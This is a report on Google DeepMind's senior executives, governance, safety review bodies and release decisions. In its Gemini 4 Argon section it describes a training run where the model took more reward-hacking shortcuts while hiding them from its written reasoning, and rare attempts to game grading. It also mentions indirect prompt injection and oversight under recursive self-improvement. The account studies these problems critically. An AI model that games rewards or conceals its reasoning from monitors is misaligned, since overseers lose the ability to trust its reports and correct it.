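# DeepMind's senior executives besides its founders: Koray Kavukcuoglu, Lila Ibrahim, Pushmeet Kohli and their colleagues

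## How DeepMind was run and who shared the work with its founders

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory headquartered in London, with about 6,000 employees. It belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has been called Google DeepMind since 2023. Its best-known early systems are AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It now also builds Gemini, a family of general-purpose AI models, and the app that runs on them. The three founders set the laboratory's direction, but they shared power with the company that paid for the work and, increasingly, with executives below them.

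### From start-up to Google's main AI unit

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in November 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people or better. Hassabis recalled in *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023), a note to staff, that many people at the time considered the idea science fiction. The company raised £2 million early on, including £1.4 million from the investor Peter Thiel. Google bought it in January 2014. *DeepMind and Google*, an article, puts the price at $600 million, while other reports range from $400 million to $650 million.

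Suleyman announced in December 2019 that he was leaving DeepMind for a policy job at Google. The two remaining founders were Hassabis, the chief executive, and Legg, the scientist most concerned with AGI.

The largest change came in April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its AI research team, whose work included the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months earlier and drawn the public's attention while the two Google laboratories worked in parallel. *Book review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, quotes Hassabis from this period as saying that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". In October 2024 Google added the Gemini app team to the merged unit, which had its origins in research and now ran a consumer product as well.

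### Who decided what

For the first nine years under Google, authority was split roughly between the founders, who chose the research, and Google, which owned and funded the company and decided what legal form it could take. Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating the sale. *DeepMind and Google* describes terms under which the laboratory would operate as a separate entity from its new parent. There was also to be an ethics board. Suleyman was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for one, according to *Book review*. Neither company would name the board's members, so outsiders could not judge whether it ever restrained anyone.

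DeepMind's managers wanted firmer protection than this, so they negotiated with Google for a more independent structure. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form that non-profit groups use. Google called off the talks in April 2021, as Singh (2021) recounts in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review the laboratory's work. Such a board may well catch a careless project, but it is a poor substitute for independence because Google's own employees would be judging Google's plans.

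The merger then took the laboratory further from what its managers had asked for. Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, set out the new arrangement in *Google DeepMind*, a joint message to staff. Hassabis became head of the combined unit and responsible for Google's most capable AI systems. Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, became Google's chief scientist. He also took charge of the most important technical projects, but reported to Pichai rather than Hassabis. The first of these projects, a series of models that could handle several kinds of data, such as text and images, became Gemini.

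Hassabis announced a Scientific Board, led by DeepMind's head of research, Koray Kavukcuoglu, to oversee the unit's research. Two founders, Hassabis and Legg, were to choose its members with Dean, Kavukcuoglu and Zoubin Ghahramani, who had led Google Brain. Eli Collins joined the leadership team as vice president of product. Hassabis wrote that the unit needed "to simplify the way we make decisions". In practice, this meant that fewer groups made decisions separately and that the unit worked more closely with Google's product teams.

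In return, DeepMind got Google's computing resources and a direct route into products that billions of people use. The transfer of the Gemini app extended that route. In *The AI opportunity*, Pichai (2024) said the transfer would improve feedback between the people who build the models and those who build the app, speed up the release of new models, and make post-training (the stage at which developers adjust a trained model's behaviour) more efficient. These are good reasons if the aim is a better product, but the transfer also brought the pressure to release models inside the organisation that was supposed to decide whether they were ready.

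Hassabis cut back his role in managing Gemini, the company's main model, soon after the project began in 2023 and left it to his deputies, according to two of the people who spoke to Reuters for Cai's *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (2026). He kept enough influence to get in the way of some commercial plans. An earlier Reuters investigation found that he had worked against certain efforts that could have brought Alphabet new revenue, although his allies at Google rejected the idea that he neglected the business.

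Google controlled the supply of its specialised AI chips, which DeepMind and Google's cloud business both need, and Cai reports tension between them over how to divide a limited stock. Sergey Brin, one of Google's two founders, also had a say, though he no longer holds an executive title. One anonymous source familiar with his efforts told Reuters that he had used his standing to steer resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. This is one of the areas of AI research that most worries safety researchers. Google did not make Brin available for an interview.

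In August 2026 Kavukcuoglu took over the running of DeepMind and Hassabis became its chair. Three engineers told Nolan (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026) that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and that Google was partly absorbing the lab. A Google spokesperson denied the shift and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The change of leader is weak evidence either way, since Hassabis had also reported to Pichai. The staff meeting the next day provides better evidence. According to Cai, the two leaders announced there that several non-technical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure.

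One of the teams being moved worked on responsibility, an area Google had earlier brought into DeepMind. At the 2023 merger, Google left research on responsible AI outside the new unit, in Google Research, under the executive James Manyika. In April 2024 it moved those teams into DeepMind, and its *Building for our AI future* said they should be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". In late August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that Google was shifting a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some employees feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reported worries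 about the team's access.

The 2026 team may not include the same people as the 2024 teams. Still, Google's 2024 reasoning that such staff benefit from sitting near the models implies that sitting further away should hurt them, which counts against the later decision. The harm could be small if Gemini's engineers must still show the team each model in good time and wait for its findings, but large if access now depends on goodwill.

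Outsiders can check some of this work through two kinds of document. The Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind first published in 2024, describes which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model nears them. A model card, which a developer publishes with a model, reports that model's abilities, limits and safety test results. When a card is late or lacks detail, it is hard to tell whether the company followed the framework for that model.

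### The other executives

Tom Lue was general counsel and head of governance at DeepMind and later became vice president of frontier AI global affairs, overseeing the legal, public policy, and frontier AI safety and governance teams, according to the Stanford profile *Tom Lue*. Lue had previously been deputy general counsel at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, and before that had worked in government, including as acting general counsel of the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Lue held the global affairs title in September 2025, when the law firm Mayer Brown published an interview.

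Under Lue, the people who worked on safety governance and those who worked on public policy already had the same boss before the responsibility team's move in 2026. Critics of the move disliked seeing safety staff placed next to lobbyists, but the new effect was to put safety staff further from the engineers.

Lue's public remarks on responsibility are general. One theme of the interview, Mayer Brown's *Leadership in the Law* (2025), was how to help a company be "both bold and responsible". Pichai and Hassabis had used the same two adjectives to describe the merger two years earlier. Nobody at the company would dispute the phrase, and outsiders can't test it, because it leaves open which quality should take priority when the two conflict.

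Owen Larter also works on policy. In June 2026 Larter appeared as senior director and head of frontier policy and public affairs on a podcast, Frazier and Larter's *Scaling Laws* (2026). The conversation covered coordination between governments, DeepMind's partnerships with individual countries and the Frontier Model Forum, through which the leading AI companies share safety practices.

Jasjeet Sekhon, a former professor at Harvard and Yale and former chief scientist of the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, joined in 2026 as chief strategy officer. "I am committed to shepherding this technology responsibly to benefit everyone," Sekhon wrote on LinkedIn, in a post that CRN quoted in *Google DeepMind Hires New AI Chief Strategy Leader*. Sekhon also called DeepMind the frontier laboratory best placed to develop AGI safely. The commitment is a new hire's statement of intent, and there has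 been little time to compare it with Sekhon's record in the job.

On the research side, Ghahramani is still a vice president in late 2026. A professor of information engineering at Cambridge, he made his name in Bayesian machine learning, which uses probability to represent how uncertain a system should be about its conclusions. When Google Brain and DeepMind merged, he began reporting to Kavukcuoglu, so the head of one research group now worked for the head of the other. Now that Dean has gone, Ghahramani is the most senior member of the old Google Brain leadership still in place.

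Josh Woodward has the product role. Google's *Featured authors* page lists him as vice president of Google Labs, the Gemini app and AI Studio, a tool for software developers. When Hassabis handed over in August 2026, he expressed confidence in the executives who would carry on, naming only Kavukcuoglu and Woodward (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, 2026). The Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users by then, so decisions about its safeguards affect a very large number of people.

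Several other senior figures had left by then. In one week in June 2026, Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Dean, who had been at Google for 27 years, and Oriol Vinyals left in August to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. They had been Gemini's two original technical co-leads. Alphabet was among the first investors in Discovery Loop, which is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a business to a public purpose alongside profit.

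Dean gave a reason that touches on responsibility. He told the New York Times that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that may not be in the company's purest financial interest, as Nolan reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). This falls well short of accusing Google of anything, and a founder of a new company has good reason to praise its structure. But DeepMind's managers had sought much the same freedom in the talks that ended in 2021. The departures also affected staff under these leaders more immediately. Some had been unusually free to pursue research unrelated to training Gemini, and Cai found that Google did not immediately say what would happen to their projects.

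Three executives had more say than these colleagues in the decisions that matter most for safety. Kavukcuoglu led research before he took charge of the whole unit. Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer from 2018 and now chief AI readiness officer, ran operations. She also co-chaired the internal Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research, projects and partnerships against the company's AI principles. Pushmeet Kohli built a team for safe and reliable AI and then the science unit.

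## Koray Kavukcuoglu: from head of research to head of Google DeepMind

Koray Kavukcuoglu has worked at DeepMind for most of its existence, first building neural networks and later managing other researchers who did. Since 2025 he has also been responsible for getting DeepMind's research into Google's products. He has said much less in public about the risks of AI than Hassabis or Legg have, so the releases he oversaw are at least as good a guide to his approach as his statements.

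### From Atari games to Google's products

Kavukcuoglu, who was born in Turkey, was an aerospace engineer before he earned a doctorate in computer science and worked under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, at New York University. He joined DeepMind as a researcher in 2012, according to Albergotti's *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* (2025). He founded its deep learning team, which trained many-layered neural networks to find useful patterns in raw data. Constantin's *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (2026) reports that LeCun calls him a great engineer who picked up rare skills in managing research.

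Google's staff profile *Koray Kavukcuoglu* highlights two of the team's systems, DQN and WaveNet. DQN, short for deep Q-network, learned to play Atari video games from the pixels and the score, without being given the rules. It estimated the total score that would follow each possible move and usually chose the move with the highest estimate. It then corrected that estimate using the points it had just won plus its forecast of the score still to come from the next screen.

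Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tried the method on seven games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). It beat earlier learning methods on six of them and an expert human player on three. A later version, which the team published in Nature in 2015, played 49 games with the same network design and settings, and reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of them. It made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge, where the first points come only after a long run of correct moves. Still, DQN showed that a single learning method could master many different tasks without engineers rewriting it for each one, which was the idea the founders had based the company on.

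WaveNet, from 2016, generated speech one sound-wave sample at a time, predicting each of 16,000 samples per second from those before it. Most systems at the time either stitched together fragments of recordings or produced a buzzy synthetic voice. Listeners rated WaveNet's American English 4.21 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.86 for the best older system and 4.55 for recordings of a real person, so it closed about half the gap with human speech. A year later Google was using a faster version as the voice of its Assistant, an early case of work from Kavukcuoglu's team reaching a mass-market product.

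Kavukcuoglu rose to vice president of research and then, after the merger with Google Brain, to chief technology officer. In June 2025 Pichai also made him Google's chief AI architect, a senior vice president responsible for getting DeepMind's models into products across the company. In a memo that Albergotti saw, Pichai set the goals of "more seamless integration, faster iteration, and greater efficiency". Kavukcuoglu kept his job under Hassabis, began reporting to Pichai as well, and moved from London to Mountain View.

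### The change of August 2026

On August 5, 2026, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, while continuing to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu became senior vice president of Google DeepMind, now reporting only to Pichai, and remained chief AI architect. He oversees the development of Gemini, frontier AI research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and Google's tools for developers. No one took over the title of chief executive. Alphabet's shares fell by around 5% on the news, Nolan reported.

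Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture. He would continue to advise Kavukcuoglu. Kavukcuoglu, whose job for the previous year had been to speed up products, now has authority over Gemini, and Hassabis, the founder who talks most about getting the arrival of AGI right, advises on it.

There are two accounts of why Hassabis moved. According to Google, he had been stepping back from daily management for a year, had never much liked being a technology executive, and chose to return to science. Constantin also reports a more critical account, in which Hassabis demanded more control after Google's image generator failed in 2024, and got it. By that account, he had asked to run the organisation that missed its deadlines in 2026.

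Google had also missed deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro. It presented the model at its developer conference in May and promised it for June, but missed that date and another in mid-July. The model was still unreleased when the leadership changed. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had neglected its models' coding abilities. But Hassabis wrote that Gemini had been in the hands of Kavukcuoglu and the other leads "for a while". If Pichai reorganised DeepMind because its models were late, he promoted the executive who was already leading their development. Perhaps Pichai blamed the divided chain of command more than Kavukcuoglu, or had few candidates left, since Kavukcuoglu was by then the only one of Gemini's co-leads still at Google.

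The engineers who thought power was moving to California could point out that the new head works in Mountain View and that DeepMind no longer has a chief executive of its own. One of them called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend", which seems about right. Google's spokesperson replied that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London. That may be true, but Hassabis no longer runs the unit, so his location has little bearing on where Google decides what Gemini does and when it ships. The promise of research autonomy is more relevant, and it will be real if Kavukcuoglu can hold back a model that Pichai wants released.

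The two sides also addressed different points about burnout. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time to catch up with rivals, and said that people burn out under constant crunch. Google answered that AI is an intensely competitive field and pointed to researchers who had publicly said they were excited about their work. Both accounts can be true in a laboratory with thousands of staff. The engineers were complaining about morale and lost colleagues rather than skipped safety tests, but a tired team in a hurry is less likely to find a flaw that would delay a launch.

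### What Kavukcuoglu has said about safety

Kavukcuoglu has made most of his public statements on safety in product launch posts. In December 2024, in the post introducing Gemini 2.0, he and Hassabis wrote that the only way to build AI was to be responsible from the start, and described how an internal review group had helped identify risks. He was more specific in February 2025, when he announced wider access to the same models and wrote that Google was using automated attacks to look for weaknesses, including indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. When Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, he and Hassabis wrote that it had gone through the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google model.

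The more concrete of these statements are more useful because an outsider can ask what the tests were and look for the results. But "most comprehensive" only compares the testing with that of Google's earlier models, and a company can keep that promise and still test too little.

In a memo to staff in August 2026, Kavukcuoglu wrote that DeepMind's mission to build AI responsibly "does not change" and that his "primary focus" was a clear path to delivering the Gemini roadmap. "We must operate with absolute intention and velocity," he added, in a passage that Axios published in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. It would be unfair to read much into a few lines meant to steady a shaken staff, but he treats responsibility as something DeepMind already has and delivery as what needs work.

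That autumn he gave his first interview in the job, on stage in San Francisco, to Jessica Lessin, the founder of The Information. *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind* was billed as covering how Google is carrying out its AI strategy and when autonomous systems will arrive. The second subject bears on safety, because people have fewer chances to catch a system's mistakes when it acts alone for longer.

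### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025. In the launch post, Kavukcuoglu called it the company's most intelligent model. Within days, free users of the Gemini app had access to it. Google published the model card on April 16, about three weeks after the launch. An expert on AI governance called the card "meager" and "worrisome", Kahn and Nolan reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025).

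The delay mattered because Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google and the other developers that signed agreed to assess the risks of their most capable models before deploying them, to be open about how they did so, and to explain what part outsiders such as governments played. The campaign group PauseAI argues in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that the Gemini 2.5 Pro release broke these commitments. PauseAI wants a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, so it probably takes a strict view.

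In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter organised by PauseAI, according to Time magazine. They objected that Google had released the model to the public without publishing its safety information at the same time, and had not made clear how much outside bodies had tested it beforehand. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers and give the dates of their work.

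A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. But Google told Time that it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it publicly. In April, the company had defended the missing model card by calling the release experimental.

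Much of the dispute is over that word. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for a model card and let companies withhold some sensitive details, so Google can argue that it complied with the text. That argument is weak for this model, because if "experimental" covers a product that anyone with a Google account can use, a developer can delay its safety disclosures for as long as it keeps the label. The parliamentarians' definition is better because it depends on who can use the model, which also determines who can be harmed. Google may well have tested the model adequately before the launch, but for three weeks the public had to rely on the company's word.

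### Gemini 4 Argon and the hidden shortcuts

Google handled its next big launch under Kavukcuoglu's sole charge differently. On September 30, 2026, Kavukcuoglu announced a new frontier model for coding, office work and cyber defence in a post titled *Gemini 4 Argon*. The model became available on October 13, when he published a second post with the same title. Two hours later, Google published a separate safety post, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026).

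Google also published a long technical document, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It covers misuse, with sections on independent testing for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also covers loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts against its developers' wishes. This is clearly better in both timing and scope than in 2025, when there was a three-week wait.

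The most interesting disclosure is a mistake Google made in training. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, often with the help of other AI systems, to check what a model is doing. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, rewarding good results, much as DQN learned from the score. A model can then learn to earn the reward by a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training run, Google meant to penalise shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning as well. A model trained this way can avoid the penalty by hiding its shortcuts from the written reasoning instead of giving them up.

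The model mostly stopped mentioning its shortcuts. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, according to a passage of the safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took silently rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the penalty, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence.

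The figures are worse together than they look separately. If the 26% rise fairly measures the growth in shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while the ones the model admitted to would have fallen by only about a tenth. Anyone who judged the run by the vocabulary of the reasoning would have thought the problem was more than half solved.

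Dragan and Popa used the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. They also reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

Google deserves credit for publishing this, since the mistake is embarrassing and other developers can learn from the numbers. But the run was small and not part of any production model, so outsiders cannot tell from it how candid Argon's reasoning is, or how often Google has made the same error in a run that mattered. There is some reason to worry about Argon's candor. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, was unusually good at controlling what its reasoning shows, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not exist yet.

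It's also hard to say how much credit Kavukcuoglu deserves. He put his name to the launch and left the safety post to colleagues, as is normal in a large company. The report includes the episode, though as head of the unit he presumably could have kept it out.

### Recursive self-improvement

The same safety report bears on an important claim Kavukcuoglu made in an interview that the Financial Times published on November 29, 2026. He said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in DeepMind's growing capabilities and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Existing models help write code, design experiments and analyse test results for the next generation, according to 羅's Taiwanese report on the interview, *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in a few months,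 after a summer in which it could not release one flagship model.

Six weeks earlier, Google's safety report had found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved.

These statements are partly compatible. "End-to-end" refers to the whole process, from an idea to a finished model. If writing code took 30% of that time and AI cut it to nothing, the process would run only about 1.4 times as fast. So AI could be doing much of DeepMind's coding without speeding up the whole process much. But a release schedule also reflects the whole process. If AI is a major reason that finished models are coming out faster, then either the October finding was already going out of date or "significant" meant a large acceleration.

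Kavukcuoglu may also have been exaggerating the effect. Google needs to justify its spending on chips and data centres to investors, who would be glad to hear that recursive self-improvement is working. Sekhon, DeepMind's strategy chief, had already called it a "key part of the investment thesis", as Efrati reports in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*.

The difference matters because the 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework lists the ability to substantially accelerate AI progress beyond its historical rate as one of the dangerous capabilities that call for extra precautions. If Kavukcuoglu's account to the newspaper is accurate, Google should revisit the October finding in its next safety report and publish the measurements behind its conclusion.

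Although Google still aims to reach AGI first, he told the newspaper, it will not remove human oversight completely, so that systems more capable than people do not slip out of control. As 羅 paraphrases it, this promise sets only a minimum. Google could keep it while greatly reducing oversight, since someone who approves hundreds of AI-written changes a day is still overseeing them in a sense. Reviewers working at that pace will depend heavily on what the models write about their own work to catch a bad change, and Google's accidental experiment showed how easily training can make those accounts unreliable.

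## Lila Ibrahim: operations, release reviews and the promise on weapons

Lila Ibrahim came to oversee many of the people whose job was to check the models Kavukcuoglu was building at DeepMind. In 2024 she made staff a promise about weapons, and Google's later decisions have made that promise harder to keep.

### How an operations job came to include safety

DeepMind hired Ibrahim as its first chief operating officer. In *Our first COO Lila Ibrahim takes DeepMind to the next level*, Hassabis (2018) wrote that she would work with him to "design, build and manage our next phase of growth". He did not put her in charge of ethics or values, though she praised the team's "strong commitment to ethics and values" in the announcement. She had designed microprocessors at Intel, served as chief of staff to its chief executive, and been chief operating officer of Coursera, an online education company.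 She had no background in AI, and spent 50 hours in interviews before she and DeepMind decided to work together.

Ibrahim's duties include partnerships, social impact, external affairs, ethics and responsibility, legal, communications and government relations, according to the Milken Institute's speaker profile, *Lila Ibrahim*. The World Economic Forum's *Lila Ibrahim* adds operations, policy and personnel. In a 2025 podcast interview, Masters of Scale's *How Google DeepMind is building AI that can help humanity*, she said she also oversaw all of the company's responsibility and frontier safety work.

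This arrangement created a conflict of interest. Ibrahim would have to back a reviewer's objection, but she also ran the operations that got products to market and the communications team that would have to explain any delay. However, a chief operating officer can take an objection straight to the chief executive, which the head of a small ethics team often can't. DeepMind has said little about cases where her duties conflicted, which would be the best evidence of whether her access outweighed the conflict.

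In 2026 Ibrahim took the new post of chief AI readiness officer. According to *Chief AI Readiness Officer, Google DeepMind*, a profile from Team4Tech, the education charity she founded, she leads teams that work with industry, schools, governments and civil society to prepare the world for more capable AI. Her old job gave her more power over what DeepMind releases, because it included assessing whether models were ready for public use.

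She stayed on through the August 2026 change of leadership (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s chief AI exec started out detasseling corn in Indiana*). Pichai and Hassabis named no new chief operating officer when they announced that change. Other people already do parts of the job. Tom Lue oversees legal, policy and safety governance, and Google has been moving several non-technical teams into its own corporate structure, so there may not be much of the old post left to fill.

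### What the Responsibility and Safety Council can do

Google DeepMind calls the Responsibility and Safety Council its "longstanding" review group. It appears to be a renamed version of the Institutional Review Committee that DeepMind described in 2022. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* web page lists Ibrahim and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, as the council's co-chairs. The page still gave Ibrahim's old title in March 2026, and it is unclear whether she remained co-chair after changing jobs.

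The 2022 committee met every two weeks. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, safety and security experts, engineers and policy staff. These were all employees, but the committee could ask for outside advice.

Ibrahim told Masters of Scale that the Council reviews all of DeepMind's models, as well as research areas that teams are still identifying. The reviewers discuss the possible benefits and harms with the researchers, including how to secure the benefits and reduce the harms. Starting early is sensible because a team that has spent a year on a model will be much less willing to drop it.

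The standard for these reviews is Google's AI Principles, the company's public list of commitments on AI. *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI* (Belias, 2024), a slide deck by DeepMind's head of product policy, described the Council's task in nearly the same words as the later web page.

The Council's formal power looks modest. In 2022 DeepMind wrote that reviewers regularly suggested changing or slowing work, and identified projects that needed more outside consultation. DeepMind now describes the Council as "advising and partnering with" research and product teams. A separate Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind has the power to approve a model's release, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Google has not explained whose view prevails if the Council objects and the forum wants to go ahead.

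Shane Legg leads an AGI Safety Council, which works with Ibrahim's group on extreme risks. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members, advises on the long term.

None of these descriptions mentions outside members or published decisions. An outsider can read the model card for a finished model, but can't find out whether the Council objected to the model, what the Council asked for, or how often teams ignored its advice. An advisory board can still have a lot of influence if executives listen to it, but the public has only the executives' word that they do.

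### AlphaFold as the worked example

DeepMind has described one review in detail. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (2022) explains how the company decided to share AlphaFold. Its five authors include Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and Ibrahim, DeepMind's three most important executives after the founders.

The work began before a 2020 competition in protein structure prediction, when the team realised that AlphaFold might do very well. DeepMind's staff lacked expertise in many of the risks, so they consulted more than 30 leaders in fields including biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights.

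The first question was whether AlphaFold could help someone cause harm with proteins, by accident or on purpose. The experts persuaded DeepMind that AlphaFold would not make this meaningfully easier, because many practical barriers would remain. They warned that later advances would need their own evaluation. Many also argued strongly that AlphaFold would do the most good if access was free and widespread, since it was useful across many areas of science.

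The second question was whether to release AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions. DeepMind had considered leaving them out, but the outside experts convinced it to include them and label the confidence of each part of a structure. TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety* (2023) explained that this was useful because low confidence is often a sign that the protein has no fixed shape there.

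The experts also worried that a free tool would mostly help well-funded scientists. DeepMind responded with partnerships on neglected diseases such as leishmaniasis and Chagas disease. Ibrahim later said the company had noticed low use of the database in Africa and had helped train researchers there who could then train others.

The committee endorsed a set of releases. DeepMind published two papers in Nature and released the code and a tool that let anyone enter a protein sequence and get a structure. With the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public body, it built a free database that grew to more than 200 million structures. As of September 2022, DeepMind knew of no misuse.

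This was a good process, and the advice on weak predictions changed the outcome. But it was an easy case for a review, because the experts wanted wide release, which also made DeepMind famous. The paper does not list lost revenue among the considerations, and it gives no example of a project that the committee had stopped.

AlphaFold 3 was a harder case because it was commercially valuable. It could also predict how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. When DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published the model in Nature in May 2024, this time they withheld the code. Scientists got a written outline of the algorithm and a free website for non-commercial use, which limited the number of daily predictions and the choice of molecules.

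More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter to Nature arguing that other researchers could not properly check or build on the results without the code, and that the journal had failed to apply its own code-sharing rules. Kohli told the journal's reporters that DeepMind had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery. Within days he promised to release the model to academics within six months.

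DeepMind kept that promise in November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but academics had to apply for the weights, the trained numbers that the code needs to make predictions. Isomorphic's interests probably did more to keep the code closed in May than any danger from the model, since Kohli's own explanation was commercial and the company moved quickly once scientists complained. The experts' earlier warning about future advances could still justify some caution with a more capable model. Google DeepMind now presents the website as an example of broadening access to AlphaFold 3. The website gives more access than none, but less than the company gave to the previous version.

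### Warning about extinction while building AI

In May 2023 Ibrahim signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, including Hassabis and the heads of other leading AI companies.

She said little in interviews to explain why. In an email interview for a TNW article published the following month, the risks she named were "bias, safety and inequality". She described four parts of DeepMind's approach: scientific testing and peer review, mixed teams of reviewers, written principles, and outside experts. All four are worthwhile, but none is specific to a system that could escape human control.

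Ibrahim told Masters of Scale in 2025 that DeepMind sees risks on a continuum, from bias and misinformation, through deliberate misuse, to questions of who is in control and whose values the technology follows. She said DeepMind researches all of these alongside its technical work. Her example was a report on the ethics of AI assistants, which DeepMind published when it first demonstrated Astra, its prototype assistant.

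Ibrahim defends both warning about AI and building it by arguing that a developer should manage the risks while "investing in the opportunity", because the possible benefits to science, health and education are so large. This is an argument about how to build AI, but to justify building something that might cause extinction, she would also need to argue that the world is safer with DeepMind in the race than without it. AI companies usually argue this by claiming that less careful rivals would build the same systems anyway. That may be true, but every company in the race can make the same claim about the others.

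Critics of the 2023 statement objected that it served the companies whose leaders signed it. They said it advertised those companies' products as immensely powerful, drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, and could encourage regulation that only large firms can afford to follow. Ibrahim did not address this objection in either interview. Her continuum is a partial reply to the complaint about present harms, since she puts bias and misinformation on it and says DeepMind studies them, but it does not address the other two complaints. A signature can be both sincere and good for business, so a better test of sincerity is whether the signatory accepts sacrifices that follow from the warning.

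Another of her views fits badly with the statement. She told Masters of Scale that the technology is imperfect, that problems may happen after release, and that what matters then is how fast a company can respond and learn. She likes the Japanese idea of kaizen, or continuous improvement. This approach is a sound way to deal with a biased or inaccurate chatbot, but it can't be the main plan for preventing extinction, because nobody would be left to learn. She also said that responsibility "should never be a bolt-on" and has to start when developers train a model, which fits the statement better.

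### What she promised about weapons

DeepMind's commitment against military work had narrowed before Ibrahim spoke about it. When Google bought the company in 2014, DeepMind's leaders obtained a promise that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes, according to TIME. The ethics board that they hoped would govern such uses met only once. Google's AI Principles soon replaced it, ruling out building weapons but letting Google sell AI to armed forces.

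On May 16, 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, sent a letter to the company's leaders. They were worried about reports of Google's military contracts, including one to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli military under a larger agreement called Project Nimbus. They asked the leaders to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, to cut off military access to DeepMind's technology, and to set up a body to prevent such use in future.

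Ibrahim answered for the executives at a staff meeting in June. According to notes from the meeting, which TIME paraphrased, she said that DeepMind would neither design nor deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. She added that Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy legally bound its cloud customers. She also said she was proud of Google's record on safe and responsible AI, and that this record was why she had joined and stayed.

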